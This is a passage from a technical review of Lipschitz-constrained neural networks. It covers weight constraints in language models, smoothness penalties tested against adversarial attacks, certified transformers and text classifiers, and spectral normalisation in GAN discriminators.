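A smaller Lipschitz bound can make a network more robust to adversarial attacks, as two of the CIFAR-10 networks show. Both are feedforward networks with three weight matrices, and they classify unperturbed images about equally well. The one trained with AdamW and weight decay has a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, and the one trained with Muon and soft cap has a bound of 15.2. As the attacks on 2,000 test images grew stronger, the soft-cap network's accuracy and confidence fell more gradually, and it took larger perturbations to fool it.

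These bounds look larger than those of the certified classifiers described earlier because they are measured in the RMS norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and the network has ten logits, so the equivalent Euclidean bounds are 435 and 0.87. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, certifying an image at the usual radius of 36/255 would require a margin of 87 for the first network and 0.17 for the second. The soft-cap network's bound is therefore small enough to make certificates possible, although the reported test measures resistance to particular attacks.

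The constraint also did not visibly hurt performance on a small language task. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, reached a validation loss of 1.29 and an accuracy of 60%. Andrej Karpathy's published model for the same text is wider and twice as deep, and has a loss of 1.47. Relaxing the bound to about 6 lowered the constrained model's loss to 1.20.

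This comparison favours the constrained model because Karpathy trained with AdamW, using settings that Newhouse and colleagues concede may not be well tuned. To reach these losses, they also had to set each residual layer's learning rate to half that of the next layer, and they do not know why this is necessary.

### Models with 145 million parameters

For a stronger baseline, Newhouse and colleagues used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible. The record they started from takes about three minutes on eight H100 GPUs. They added the four architectural changes and the weight constraints. The same architecture diverged without the weight constraints.

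| Model | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
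| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

A loss of 5.047 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.280 to choosing among 27. The model with a bound of 10 is therefore a poor language model, although it trained stably.

The model that matched the baseline used four times as many training tokens. That is less than a third of the 8.9 billion tokens in Karpathy's original training run, but it means the constraint slowed learning compared with the best current recipe. The table does not show how much the model with a bound of 10 would gain from longer training.

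Newhouse and colleagues also adapted LipsFormer to this task. After training on 0.7 billion tokens, it reached 30.1% accuracy and had a bound of 10¹³⁰. The soft-cap model in the table had a lower bound and was six percentage points more accurate. LipsFormer's cosine attention includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. Newhouse and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶, but LipsFormer's official code sets it to zero, which may leave the model with no finite bound.

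### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ shows

A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything in practice. With a margin of 5, the certified radius would be far below 10⁻⁴⁵, roughly the smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit format can represent. By the calculation above, no activation can exceed about 10²⁰, and for any input change representable in that format, this limits the change in output more tightly than the Lipschitz bound does.

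The model's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound of about 10²⁷⁵, so the bound does not show that the model is steep. Newhouse and colleagues suspect the constant is smaller because the largest activation entry they observed over 393,000 tokens was 160. Using 160 in place of the worst-case activation sizes lowers the result to about 10¹⁰⁷, which is still far too large to be useful and is no longer guaranteed to hold for all inputs. The rest of the looseness comes from multiplying worst cases across 24 blocks, as in any product bound.

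In the experiment, no 145-million-parameter model had both good accuracy and a small Lipschitz bound, but the experiment tested only these layers and this way of computing the bound. It therefore doesn't settle whether an accurate language model needs a large Lipschitz constant.

Even the bound of 10 would not guarantee that a prediction stays the same when one word changes. Two token vectors with RMS norm 1 and unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart, so swapping one for the other could move the logits by an RMS distance of up to 14. This model's logits have an RMS norm of at most about 8, so no change can exceed about 16 anyway. Because the RMS norm averages over the whole vocabulary, individual logits could move much further than 14.

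The enforcement was approximate too. Spectral normalisation used only two iterations per step, and the weight norms ended up around 10% above their limits.

The practical benefit was stable training without normalisation layers or a limit on the logits. The constrained models' largest activations were also hundreds of times smaller than the baseline's. Small activations are easier to store in low-precision formats, and the constrained models already ran their main matrix products in 8-bit arithmetic. Newhouse and colleagues suggest testing whether small activations help low-precision training and inference more generally, and whether training remains stable at larger scale.

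### Weight control in larger models

Developers of much larger models also limit weights or attention scores to keep training stable, but the methods below do not provide an input-output Lipschitz bound.

The largest example is *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's report on a language model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any token. Muon made training efficient, but attention scores tended to grow without limit, so the team added a step called QK-Clip. They named the combination MuonClip and used it to train on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

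After each update, QK-Clip compares the largest attention score a head has just produced with a threshold t. If the score exceeds t, the method multiplies the head's scores by γ, which is t divided by the largest score. It does this by splitting γ between the query and key weights, according to Kimi's web page on the model. With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, γ is 0.25, and an even split halves both weight matrices. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes, clipping was no longer triggered later in training because the scores had fallen on their own.

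QK-Clip does not bound the Lipschitz constant. It reacts to scores on training data, so another input could produce larger ones. It also does not change the value weights, as *DriveZero* (2026) notes for a driving model that uses the method with a threshold of 1,000. In the earlier example with tokens 0, 10 and −10 and all weights equal to 1, the largest score is 100, so a threshold of 100 changes nothing, and the zero token's output changes 67 times as fast as the token itself. Doubling the value weight doubles that rate without changing any score.

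Large scores are not always a fault. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in the widely used open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Clipping at 100 would have rescaled about 27 heads whose scores are large by design, and further training hardly changed the largest score. Clipping can also do damage when several heads share one key matrix. In preliminary experiments for the language model *Motif 3* (2026), repeated clipping drove the shared key weights towards zero until the developers shifted more of the reduction to the queries.

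*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that fixes the spectral norm of each hidden weight matrix at R = c√(outputs/inputs), where c is a constant the user chooses. The optimiser first finds the Muon-like update that reduces the loss fastest without, to first order, changing the largest singular value. It then rescales the matrix to remove the small remaining error. The other singular values can take any value up to R.

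With this constraint, a transformer with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, reached AdamW's final validation loss in 19% fewer steps than AdamW, while Muon took 12% fewer. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 56.4%, compared with 54.8% for AdamW and 55.3% for Muon. Each step took 14% longer than with AdamW, so it reached that loss in about 8% less time. A simpler variant that only rescales the weights before each update took 1% longer per step than Muon and averaged 56.2% on the benchmarks.

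These results are consistent with the large performance loss that Newhouse and colleagues found, because Xie and colleagues keep the normalisation layers and do not try to bound the whole model. Limiting weight norms hurts performance little as long as normalisation can still rescale the activations. The 1.7-billion-parameter model normalises its tokens before each of its 56 blocks, and also normalises its queries and keys. With the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope of a normalisation layer can reach 1,000, so the layers before the blocks alone could contribute a factor of 10¹⁶⁸ to a product bound.

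*Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) instead introduces SPECTRA, which clips the spectral norm of the updates that AdamW and other optimisers produce. This lowered validation loss for every optimiser tested and led to smaller weight norms, but it does not limit how much the output can change when the input changes.

*Modular Manifolds*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post by Jeremy Bernstein, describes a version of Muon that keeps all the singular values of a weight matrix at one. It uses tangent steps and retractions like those described earlier for orthogonal weights. In a very small test on CIFAR-10, training with this version gave higher accuracy than AdamW but took longer per step.

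The Lipschitz statement in the post concerns changes to the weights. For an input x of length one,

‖(W + ΔW)x − Wx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖.

This helps set learning rates, because it limits how far one update can move a layer's output. A feedforward network of such layers with 1-Lipschitz activations would also be 1-Lipschitz in its input, like the orthogonal networks described earlier. Bernstein lists the right constraint for a transformer's attention heads as an open question.

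## Transformers regularised for smoothness and tested against attacks

In the previous section, the 145-million-parameter language model with a small Lipschitz bound predicted text poorly, and the accurate models of that size had bounds too large to be useful. Another approach keeps the standard architecture and adds a penalty to the training loss to make attention less sensitive to input changes near the training examples. The penalty guarantees nothing, so researchers judge it by attacking the trained network. The penalties described below often raise accuracy under weak attacks, but in the one published test with a strong attack, accuracy still fell below 5%.

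### How the attacks work

Most robustness tests on images use attacks that may change every colour value by up to a fixed amount, called the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one that searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and one that uses no gradients.

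These attacks use the defended network's own gradients but are otherwise the same for every network, whereas an adaptive attack is designed to exploit the weaknesses of a particular defence. The difference matters for smoothness penalties because they shrink gradients. A network can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away, so a gradient attack that starts on the flat part may miss adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. Ordinary attention can behave this way because it can be very steep near a tie between two tokens and almost flat a short distance away.

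### JaSMin and SpecFormer

The bound that Yudin and colleagues derived for attention shows that softmax is steepest when a token divides its attention among a few others. Their penalty, JaSMin, discourages such divisions. Sort a token's attention weights from largest to smallest as p₁, p₂ and so on, and define

gₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ + pₖ₊₁).

The first of these numbers, g₁, is the limit on the slope of softmax given earlier. The basic version of JaSMin takes the largest value of log g₁ among the tokens in each head, adds these values over all heads and layers, and multiplies the sum by a constant λ. A second version replaces log g₁ with log(g₁/gₖ) for a chosen k, such as 10. Both versions can average over the tokens instead of taking the largest value. The next table shows the two penalties for a token that attends to 100 tokens.

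| Attention weights | log g₁ | log(g₁/g₁₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, 0.01 each | −4.6 | 0 |
| 0.45 on each of two tokens, the rest equal | −0.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.99 on one token, the rest equal | −4.6 | 4.6 |

The basic penalty favours uniform attention and attention to a single token equally. Attention to a single token is risky because softmax is flat there but may be steep at a nearby input where two tokens tie. The ratio penalty favours only uniform attention. In the trained networks, JaSMin flattened the attention weights.

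*SpecFormer* (2024) penalises the weight matrices instead. It adds to the loss a multiple of

‖Q‖² + ‖K‖² + ‖V‖²,

summed over all heads and layers, where the norms are spectral norms. Smaller query and key matrices make the attention scores respond less to the tokens, and a smaller value matrix reduces the effect of any shift in attention. Power iteration keeps the extra computation low. The paper combines the penalty with both ordinary and adversarial training.

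Yudin and colleagues compared the two penalties on ViT-B, an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it further on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 40 passes through the data. They ran PGD for four steps and AutoAttack for ten. An attack budget of 2/255 is a change of two grey levels. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, for one setting of each penalty.

| Dataset | Penalty | Clean | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
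|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 98.6 | 67.2 | 45.5 | 19.7 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SpecFormer | 98.4 | 68.6 | 47.5 | 21.4 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | JaSMin, k = 10 | 98.2 | 69.1 | 51.6 | 26.4 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 90.9 | 39.5 | 26.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SpecFormer | 90.0 | 37.0 | 27.6 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | JaSMin, k = 10 | 89.1 | 42.5 | 33.5 | 19.6 | 3.7 |

JaSMin raised accuracy under PGD by six or seven points and lowered clean accuracy by less than two. But AutoAttack, with the same budget of 2/255, made the model misclassify nearly all the images it had classified correctly under PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack was at most 4.4% at every setting of either penalty. The gap between the two attacks is also large without any penalty, so four-step PGD is a weak test. The comparison did not include an adaptive attack, which could only have lowered these figures.

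Certified convolutional networks do far better at about this distance. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by two grey levels moves the image by 0.43 in the Euclidean norm. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of test images against every change of length up to 0.42.

Yudin and colleagues also measured the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian, excluding the patch-embedding layer, at every CIFAR-100 test image. JaSMin lowered this norm considerably, while SpecFormer's penalty hardly changed its average. So JaSMin made the network flatter at the test images, but not by enough, or not over a wide enough region, to stop a strong attack.

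A penalty on attention weights or matrices can also fall without any change in what the network computes. Each head's output passes through an output matrix, which SpecFormer's formula leaves out. Dividing V by ten and multiplying the output matrix by ten leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the penalty on V a hundred times smaller. Weight decay on the output matrix discourages this rescaling but does not prevent it.

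### ART on images

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, penalise the sensitivity of attention more directly and test the penalty on both images and text. For every coordinate of a head's output and every coordinate of its input, they define an upper limit on the partial derivative over a set of inputs. They call the collection of limits the attention sensitivity tensor. The training loss is

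(1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × (sum of all the limits).

Their algorithm uses interval arithmetic to find the limits. It starts from a range for each input coordinate and works out the ranges that the queries, keys, scores, attention weights and finally the derivatives can take.

A full calculation would involve 3.2 billion limits for one head of the language model BERT with 256 tokens, 768 input coordinates and 64 output coordinates. However, the penalty lengthened a pass through the training data only from 4.48 to 4.52 minutes, so the software probably penalises an estimate that takes less computation. An appendix does mention an approximation based on gradients.

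The next table gives results for ViT-S, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10. It includes three of the redesigned attention layers described earlier. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, and PGD took two steps. Training time is relative to an ordinary transformer.

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 87.1% | 45.6% | 22.4% | 1.0 |
| LipsFormer | 71.1% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 5.5 |
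| L2 attention | 79.7% | 40.0% | 13.4% | 2.5 |
| LipschitzNorm | 75.8% | 33.7% | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| SpecFormer | 88.5% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 1.5 |
| ART | 85.1% | 51.2% | 48.3% | 1.25 |

All three redesigned layers did worse than ordinary attention under both attacks. They also had lower clean accuracy, but this explains only part of the difference, since LipsFormer kept 6% of its clean accuracy under PGD while the ordinary transformer kept 26%. A finite Lipschitz constant for attention evidently does not make a transformer harder to attack if the constant is large or the margins are small.

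There are reasons to doubt ART's result under PGD, which is by far the best. A second attack step lowered the ordinary transformer's accuracy by 23 points and ART's by only three. On CIFAR-100, ART's accuracy was higher under two-step PGD (26.3%) than under FGSM (25.5%), although PGD can reach every image that FGSM can. This is a common sign of gradient masking or a badly tuned attack. Bouri and colleagues argue that their penalty should help most against single-step attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it helped much more against PGD. They report no results for AutoAttack or an adaptive attack.

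On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ART raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 99.2% and accuracy under PGD from 48.0% to 62.0%. SpecFormer's accuracy under PGD was nearly the same, at 61.6%. Another architecture, ConViT-Tiny, had a clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 of 85.7% with ART and 64.7% without it. A smoothness penalty would not normally raise clean accuracy by 21 points, so the two networks may have differed in some other aspect of training.

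The penalty fell sharply, with the sum of the limits in one layer dropping from 833 to 0.04. If 0.04 really limited the sum of all the derivatives, attention would pass almost nothing from one patch to another, and later layers would have to amplify what remained. ART's penalty, like SpecFormer's, leaves out the output matrix, which could provide some of this amplification.

### ART on text

For text, Bouri and colleagues trained BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB) and to decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). They attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset, allowing changes to up to 40% of the words. The TextFooler attack replaces words with synonyms, BERT-Attack uses BERT to choose replacements that are likely in context, and TextBugger mixes replacements with typing errors. FreeLB++ is an adversarial training method that perturbs the word vectors.

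| Dataset | Training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 40.6% | 36.6% |
| IMDB | ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI | Ordinary | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI | FreeLB++ | 91.1% | 16.4% | 20.7% | 30.2% |
| QNLI | ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

These are the largest gains reported for any of the penalties, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. ART also trained about eleven times faster than FreeLB++. The attacks are standard and have fixed limits, so the results show resistance to these search methods, not to every possible substitution. The paper is also inconsistent about clean accuracy on IMDB. The model in the main results has 91.9%, but an appendix on the choice of λ gives 99.8% for a model with nearly the same robustness.

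### Certified vision transformers

A certificate does not depend on how strong the test attack was. Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. We can check this claim against two attempts to certify transformers on images, which both report results at the usual Euclidean radius of 36/255.

*CertViT* gives pretrained transformers L2 attention and then reduces the weights separately in each layer. It repeats two steps, first moving every weight towards zero by 0.01 and then adjusting the weights so that the layer still gives roughly its original outputs on the training data. Finally, it retrains the whole network. For a six-layer transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered the Lipschitz bound from 8.2 × 10¹⁶ to 9.1 and clean accuracy from 81.4% to 75.1%.

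*LipShiFT* replaces attention with channel shifts. It also uses MaxMin activations, LipsFormer's CenterNorm and the EMMA loss. The table compares both with LiResNet, a convolutional network. The LiResNet results use generated training images on all three datasets.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, CRA | CIFAR-100, CRA | Tiny ImageNet, CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT, with L2 attention | 75.1% | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
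| LipShiFT, without attention | 71.8% | 63.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| LipShiFT, with generated images | 73.6% | 65.2% | 35.8% | – |
| LiResNet, with generated images | 87.0% | 78.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% |

CertViT's low figures seem to come from the transformer rather than the training method, since the same method gave small convolutional networks CRAs of 57.3% and 69.1% on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, *CertViT* tried fourteen pretrained transformers and could certify images for only two, both of the smallest size. The better one had a CRA of 21.7%, compared with 35.0% for LiResNet. ViT-S/16 had the next-lowest Lipschitz bound, 72.9. Certifying an image at 36/255 with that bound requires a margin of 14.6, which makes the top class about two million times as probable as the runner-up. Lowering the bound made the uncertified networks slightly harder to attack. ViT-B/16, for example, gained 2.3 points of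 accuracy under PGD but lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy.

The bounds may also be too low. The paper uses 1.12 for the steepest slope of the GeLU activation, but the correct value is about 1.129. Over twelve blocks, this difference can understate the bound by up to 10%. The paper's description of the calculation includes terms for the embedding, attention and feedforward layers but not for the normalisation layers, which can be much steeper.

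A more serious doubt about LipShiFT concerns dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction p of a network's units at each step. *LipShiFT* multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 1 − p when it certifies images. In PyTorch, which the paper uses, dropout does nothing after training, so it gives no reason to lower the finished network's bound. With p = 0.5, the factor would double every certified radius. In the paper's tests, higher dropout rates raised CRA, which the paper attributes to this factor, while the highest rate gave the lowest clean accuracy. The true CRA is therefore probably lower than the table shows. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, AutoAttack at the same radius left LipShiFT with 65.0% accuracy, which is an upper limit on its true robustness at that radius.

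For transformers that use attention, the evidence on colour photographs supports Brau and colleagues' statement. On CIFAR-10, CertViT certifies less than half as many images as convolutional networks do at the same radius. The gap is smaller on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where CertViT's transformer had a CRA of 54.5% at a radius of 1.58, compared with 61.3% for a convolutional network trained with the same method. LipShiFT's published CRA is close to that of convolutional networks from 2021 to 2023, but LipShiFT has no attention layer. Xu and colleagues reported better certificates for their orthogonal attention on language tasks, but these certificates cannot be compared directly with certified accuracy on images.

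### Why text is harder to certify

Replacing a word changes its whole vector, and even the nearest synonym's vector may be far away, whereas an image can change by a tiny amount. A Lipschitz bound still applies to a word replacement, but it is useful only if the certified radius is larger than the distance between the two word vectors.

Attacks that replace several tokens are harder to certify against. If each replacement moves the input by 1, two move it by 1.41 in the Euclidean norm. Changing 40% of a 256-token review takes about 102 replacements and moves the input by about 10. A certificate with radius 1 would cover that attack only if each replacement moved its vector by no more than about 0.1.

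Bouri and colleagues report certificates of radius 1 in word-vector space for 93.8% of IMDB reviews and 89.4% of QNLI examples. These percentages include wrong predictions. Their formula divides the margin by the sensitivity of the winning logit alone, so it doesn't account for rises in the other logits. With a margin of 1, for example, the winning logit could fall by 0.6 while another rises by 0.6, which changes the prediction. They also approximate the sensitivity instead of bounding it. For both reasons, the results are estimates of robustness rather than proofs.

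The paper illustrates the certificates with a map of synonyms for "fantastic", where circles mark the certified radii. The map shows only two of the 768 dimensions of BERT's word vectors. Leaving out dimensions can only make distances look smaller, so a synonym inside a circle may lie outside the certified region.

### Certificates that count edits

Another way to certify predictions on text is to measure changes to the text by the number of edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If the winning logit leads its closest rival by a margin of M, and each edit can reduce its lead over any rival by at most L, then the prediction is certified against any number of edits below M/L.

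Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues used this idea in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025). Their method, LipsLev, trains convolutional text classifiers that are 1-Lipschitz with respect to Levenshtein distance and certifies a prediction in a single forward pass. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two.

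Convolutions suit this distance because each output depends on only a few neighbouring characters. With a window five characters wide, replacing one character changes at most five outputs. An insertion shifts the later characters but leaves most windows with the same contents, so a sum over all positions changes little. The method does not cover transformers, in which one edit can change the attention weights at every position and an insertion also gives every later token a new position vector.

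Two edits are enough for some typing errors but rarely for a synonym. Changing "movie" to "film" takes five.

### Prompts written to mislead language models

All of these text results concern classifiers that choose from a few fixed labels. Bouri and colleagues leave text generation and larger models to future work. Someone who writes a prompt to make a chatbot give a forbidden answer doesn't have to keep it close to an original prompt, and can add whole paragraphs or describe an invented situation. The chatbot's answer is also a long sequence of tokens, and a change in one early token can alter everything that follows.

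Penalties such as JaSMin and ART might make a chatbot respond more consistently to typing errors or synonyms, but these experiments do not test that. Even a valid certificate would guarantee only that the model also refuses prompts within a certain distance of one it refuses, so someone writing prompts could still look for one outside that distance that the model answers.

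## GAN discriminators under a Lipschitz constraint

A Lipschitz constraint can make a generative model easier to train, even though the model has no prediction to certify. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, mistakes for real ones. Training often fails if the discriminator becomes too good. Researchers first limited the discriminator's slope to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. Later experiments showed that the limit also helps when training does not use that distance.

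### Why a perfect discriminator stops training

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. The generator G turns a vector z of random noise into an image. The discriminator D receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts D to maximise, and G to minimise,

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over noise in the second.

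Let p and q be the probability densities of real and generated images. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), and the quantity above then equals 2JS − 2 log 2. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ E_p[log(p/m)] + ½ E_q[log(q/m)], with m = (p + q)/2.

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and log 2, about 0.69, if they do not overlap.

Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel values, so real and generated images may not overlap at all. A discriminator can then separate them perfectly. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* that the derivative of such a discriminator with respect to its input is zero, so the generator stops learning.

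Suppose every real sample is the number 0 and every generated sample is the number θ. If θ is not zero, each distribution has twice the probability of the mixture m at its own point, so JS is log 2, whether θ is 10 or 0.001. JS falls to zero only at θ = 0. Its derivative is zero at every other θ, so gradient descent on JS would not move the generated point towards 0. The Wasserstein distance, the average distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other, is |θ|. Its slope is 1 for positive θ and −1 for negative θ, so gradient descent moves the generated point towards 0. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) makes the same point with two parallel lines.

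Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), which gives larger gradients when the discriminator easily tells generated images from real ones. But the gradient is still zero if D is constant around the generated images.

### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

Computing the Wasserstein distance directly would mean finding the cheapest way to match real images with generated ones, which is impractical for large sets of images. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality replaces this search with a search over functions:

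W(p, q) = sup (E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(y)]) over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a plan moves a sample from x to y, then f(x) − f(y) is at most ‖x − y‖. Averaging over all the samples shows that the difference in f's average between the two distributions is at most the average distance the plan moves them. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance. The harder half shows that some 1-Lipschitz function reaches that smallest distance. For the two points 0 and θ, f(x) = −|x| does, since f(0) − f(θ) = |θ|.

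Without the Lipschitz condition, f(x) = −1,000|x| would give 1,000|θ|, and steeper functions would give arbitrarily large values. If the limit were on the values of f instead of its slope, say between −1 and 1, the largest difference would be 2 for every nonzero θ, so it would not measure distance either. The general theory of optimal transport uses a pair of functions, and *Training Generative Networks with general Optimal Transport distances* (2019) explains that the 1-Lipschitz condition reduces the pair to a single function.

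Arjovsky and colleagues used the theorem to design a training method, the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN). They call the discriminator a critic because it outputs any real number instead of a probability. Training adjusts the critic to increase the difference between its average outputs on real and generated images, and adjusts the generator to reduce it. If the critic is K-Lipschitz instead of 1-Lipschitz, the largest possible difference is K times the Wasserstein distance, so any fixed K works.

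### Weight clipping

WGAN limits the critic's slope by clipping each weight to the range −0.01 to 0.01 after every update. For a given architecture, this guarantees some finite Lipschitz constant. WGAN trains the critic for five steps per generator step, because a better critic gives the generator a better gradient.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained WGANs on 64-pixel-wide photographs of bedrooms, using three different generators. WGAN produced recognisable images with all three. The standard GAN learned nothing with one generator and suffered mode collapse with another, producing only a few kinds of image. WGAN's estimate of the Wasserstein distance also fell as the images improved, so it could be used to monitor training. The standard GAN's estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence often stayed near log 2, whatever the images looked like.

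"Wasserstein GAN" uses weight clipping but calls it "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". With a wide clipping range, weights can take a long time to reach the limit, which slows the critic's training, while a narrow range can make gradients vanish in deep networks. Training also sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or momentum-based optimisers.

The size of individual weights does not determine the slope of a layer. A 512 × 512 matrix whose entries all equal 0.01 has a spectral norm of 5.12, but if the signs are random, the norm is only about 0.45. Over twelve such layers, the product of the norms is about 300 million in the first case and 0.00007 in the second. A critic can therefore reach the largest slope its Lipschitz bound allows only if its weights follow a very special pattern. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) shows that so few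 functions reach this slope that a clipped network can almost never represent the optimal critic.

In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that gradients in a 12-layer critic grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of three weight-clipping limits. Training also pushed most weights to either end of the allowed range. On simple two-dimensional datasets, clipped critics learned only crude approximations of the best function.

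### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues removed the limit on weights and added a penalty on the critic's slope to its loss:

λ E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²], with λ = 10.

WGAN-GP replaces weight clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient at random points x̂, each on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. It uses these lines because the optimal critic has a gradient of length one along the lines between matched real and generated samples. For the same reason, the penalty discourages gradient lengths below one as well as above it.

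To test reliability, Gulrajani and colleagues generated 200 random combinations of depth, width, activation and normalisation, and trained each twice, once as a standard GAN and once with a gradient penalty. They judged the results by the Inception score, which is high if a pretrained classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. With the penalty, 189 of the 200 networks scored above 5, compared with 42 of the standard GANs. The counts above 7 were 109 and 6. They concede that they chose the set of architectures to show where the method succeeds.

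The penalty also made it possible to train GANs with 101-layer networks. On CIFAR-10, a smaller residual network reached an Inception score of 7.86 without using class labels, the best published result at the time. With the same architecture, however, the penalty gave about the same image quality as a standard GAN, so the gain came from being able to train better architectures.

The gradient penalty controls the slope only at the sampled points, so it does not bound the Lipschitz constant. The sampled points also move as the generator changes, which Miyato and colleagues blame for the method's instability at high learning rates. Measuring the gradient requires an extra forward and backward pass at every critic step.

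### Spectral normalisation

Miyato and colleagues returned to limiting the weights, but divided each weight matrix by its spectral norm instead of clipping its entries. This bounds the critic's slope everywhere, including far from the current images. One step of power iteration per update was enough to keep the measured norms between 1 and about 1.05. In clipped critics, a few large singular values dominated many of the weight matrices. Spectral normalisation left the singular values spread more widely, so the critic could use more features of an image.

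Miyato and colleagues normalised each convolution's kernel as if it were an ordinary matrix, ignoring the overlap between patches, so a layer's Lipschitz constant can exceed the intended value of one. For a 3 × 3 kernel, it can be as high as three. This would invalidate a certificate, but a GAN only needs the discriminator's slope to stay bounded.

The comparison used small convolutional networks. The table also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of a pretrained classifier's features differ between real and generated images, so lower is better. STL-10 is a more varied set of photographs, 48 pixels wide in this test.

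| Constraint | Loss | Inception score, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | Standard | 6.41 | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty | Wasserstein | 6.68 | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Gradient penalty | Standard | 6.93 | 37.7 | – |
| Penalty for orthogonal weights | Standard | 7.40 | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | Standard | 7.42 | 29.3 | 53.1 |
| Real images | – | 11.24 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

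A residual network with a hinge loss lowered the CIFAR-10 FID to 21.7. Spectral normalisation also worked at high learning rates where WGAN-GP failed. The orthogonality penalty matched or beat spectral normalisation in the table, but did worse when the last layer was wide. This is perhaps because the penalty forces the discriminator to use every feature, including useless ones.

On ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes and images 128 pixels wide, training without normalisation collapsed almost immediately. With the orthogonality penalty, it stopped improving after about 20,000 steps, while with spectral normalisation it kept improving. Miyato and colleagues believed theirs was the first GAN with a single generator and discriminator to produce decent images from the full dataset.

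### Whether the Wasserstein distance matters

Arjovsky and colleagues warned that when a critic has limited capacity, it is hard to know how close its estimate is to the true distance. In the MNIST test by Anil and colleagues, described earlier, a ReLU network with spectral normalisation gave an estimate less than half that of a network with orthogonal weights and MaxMin. Both estimates are lower bounds, so the ReLU network missed more than half of the true distance.

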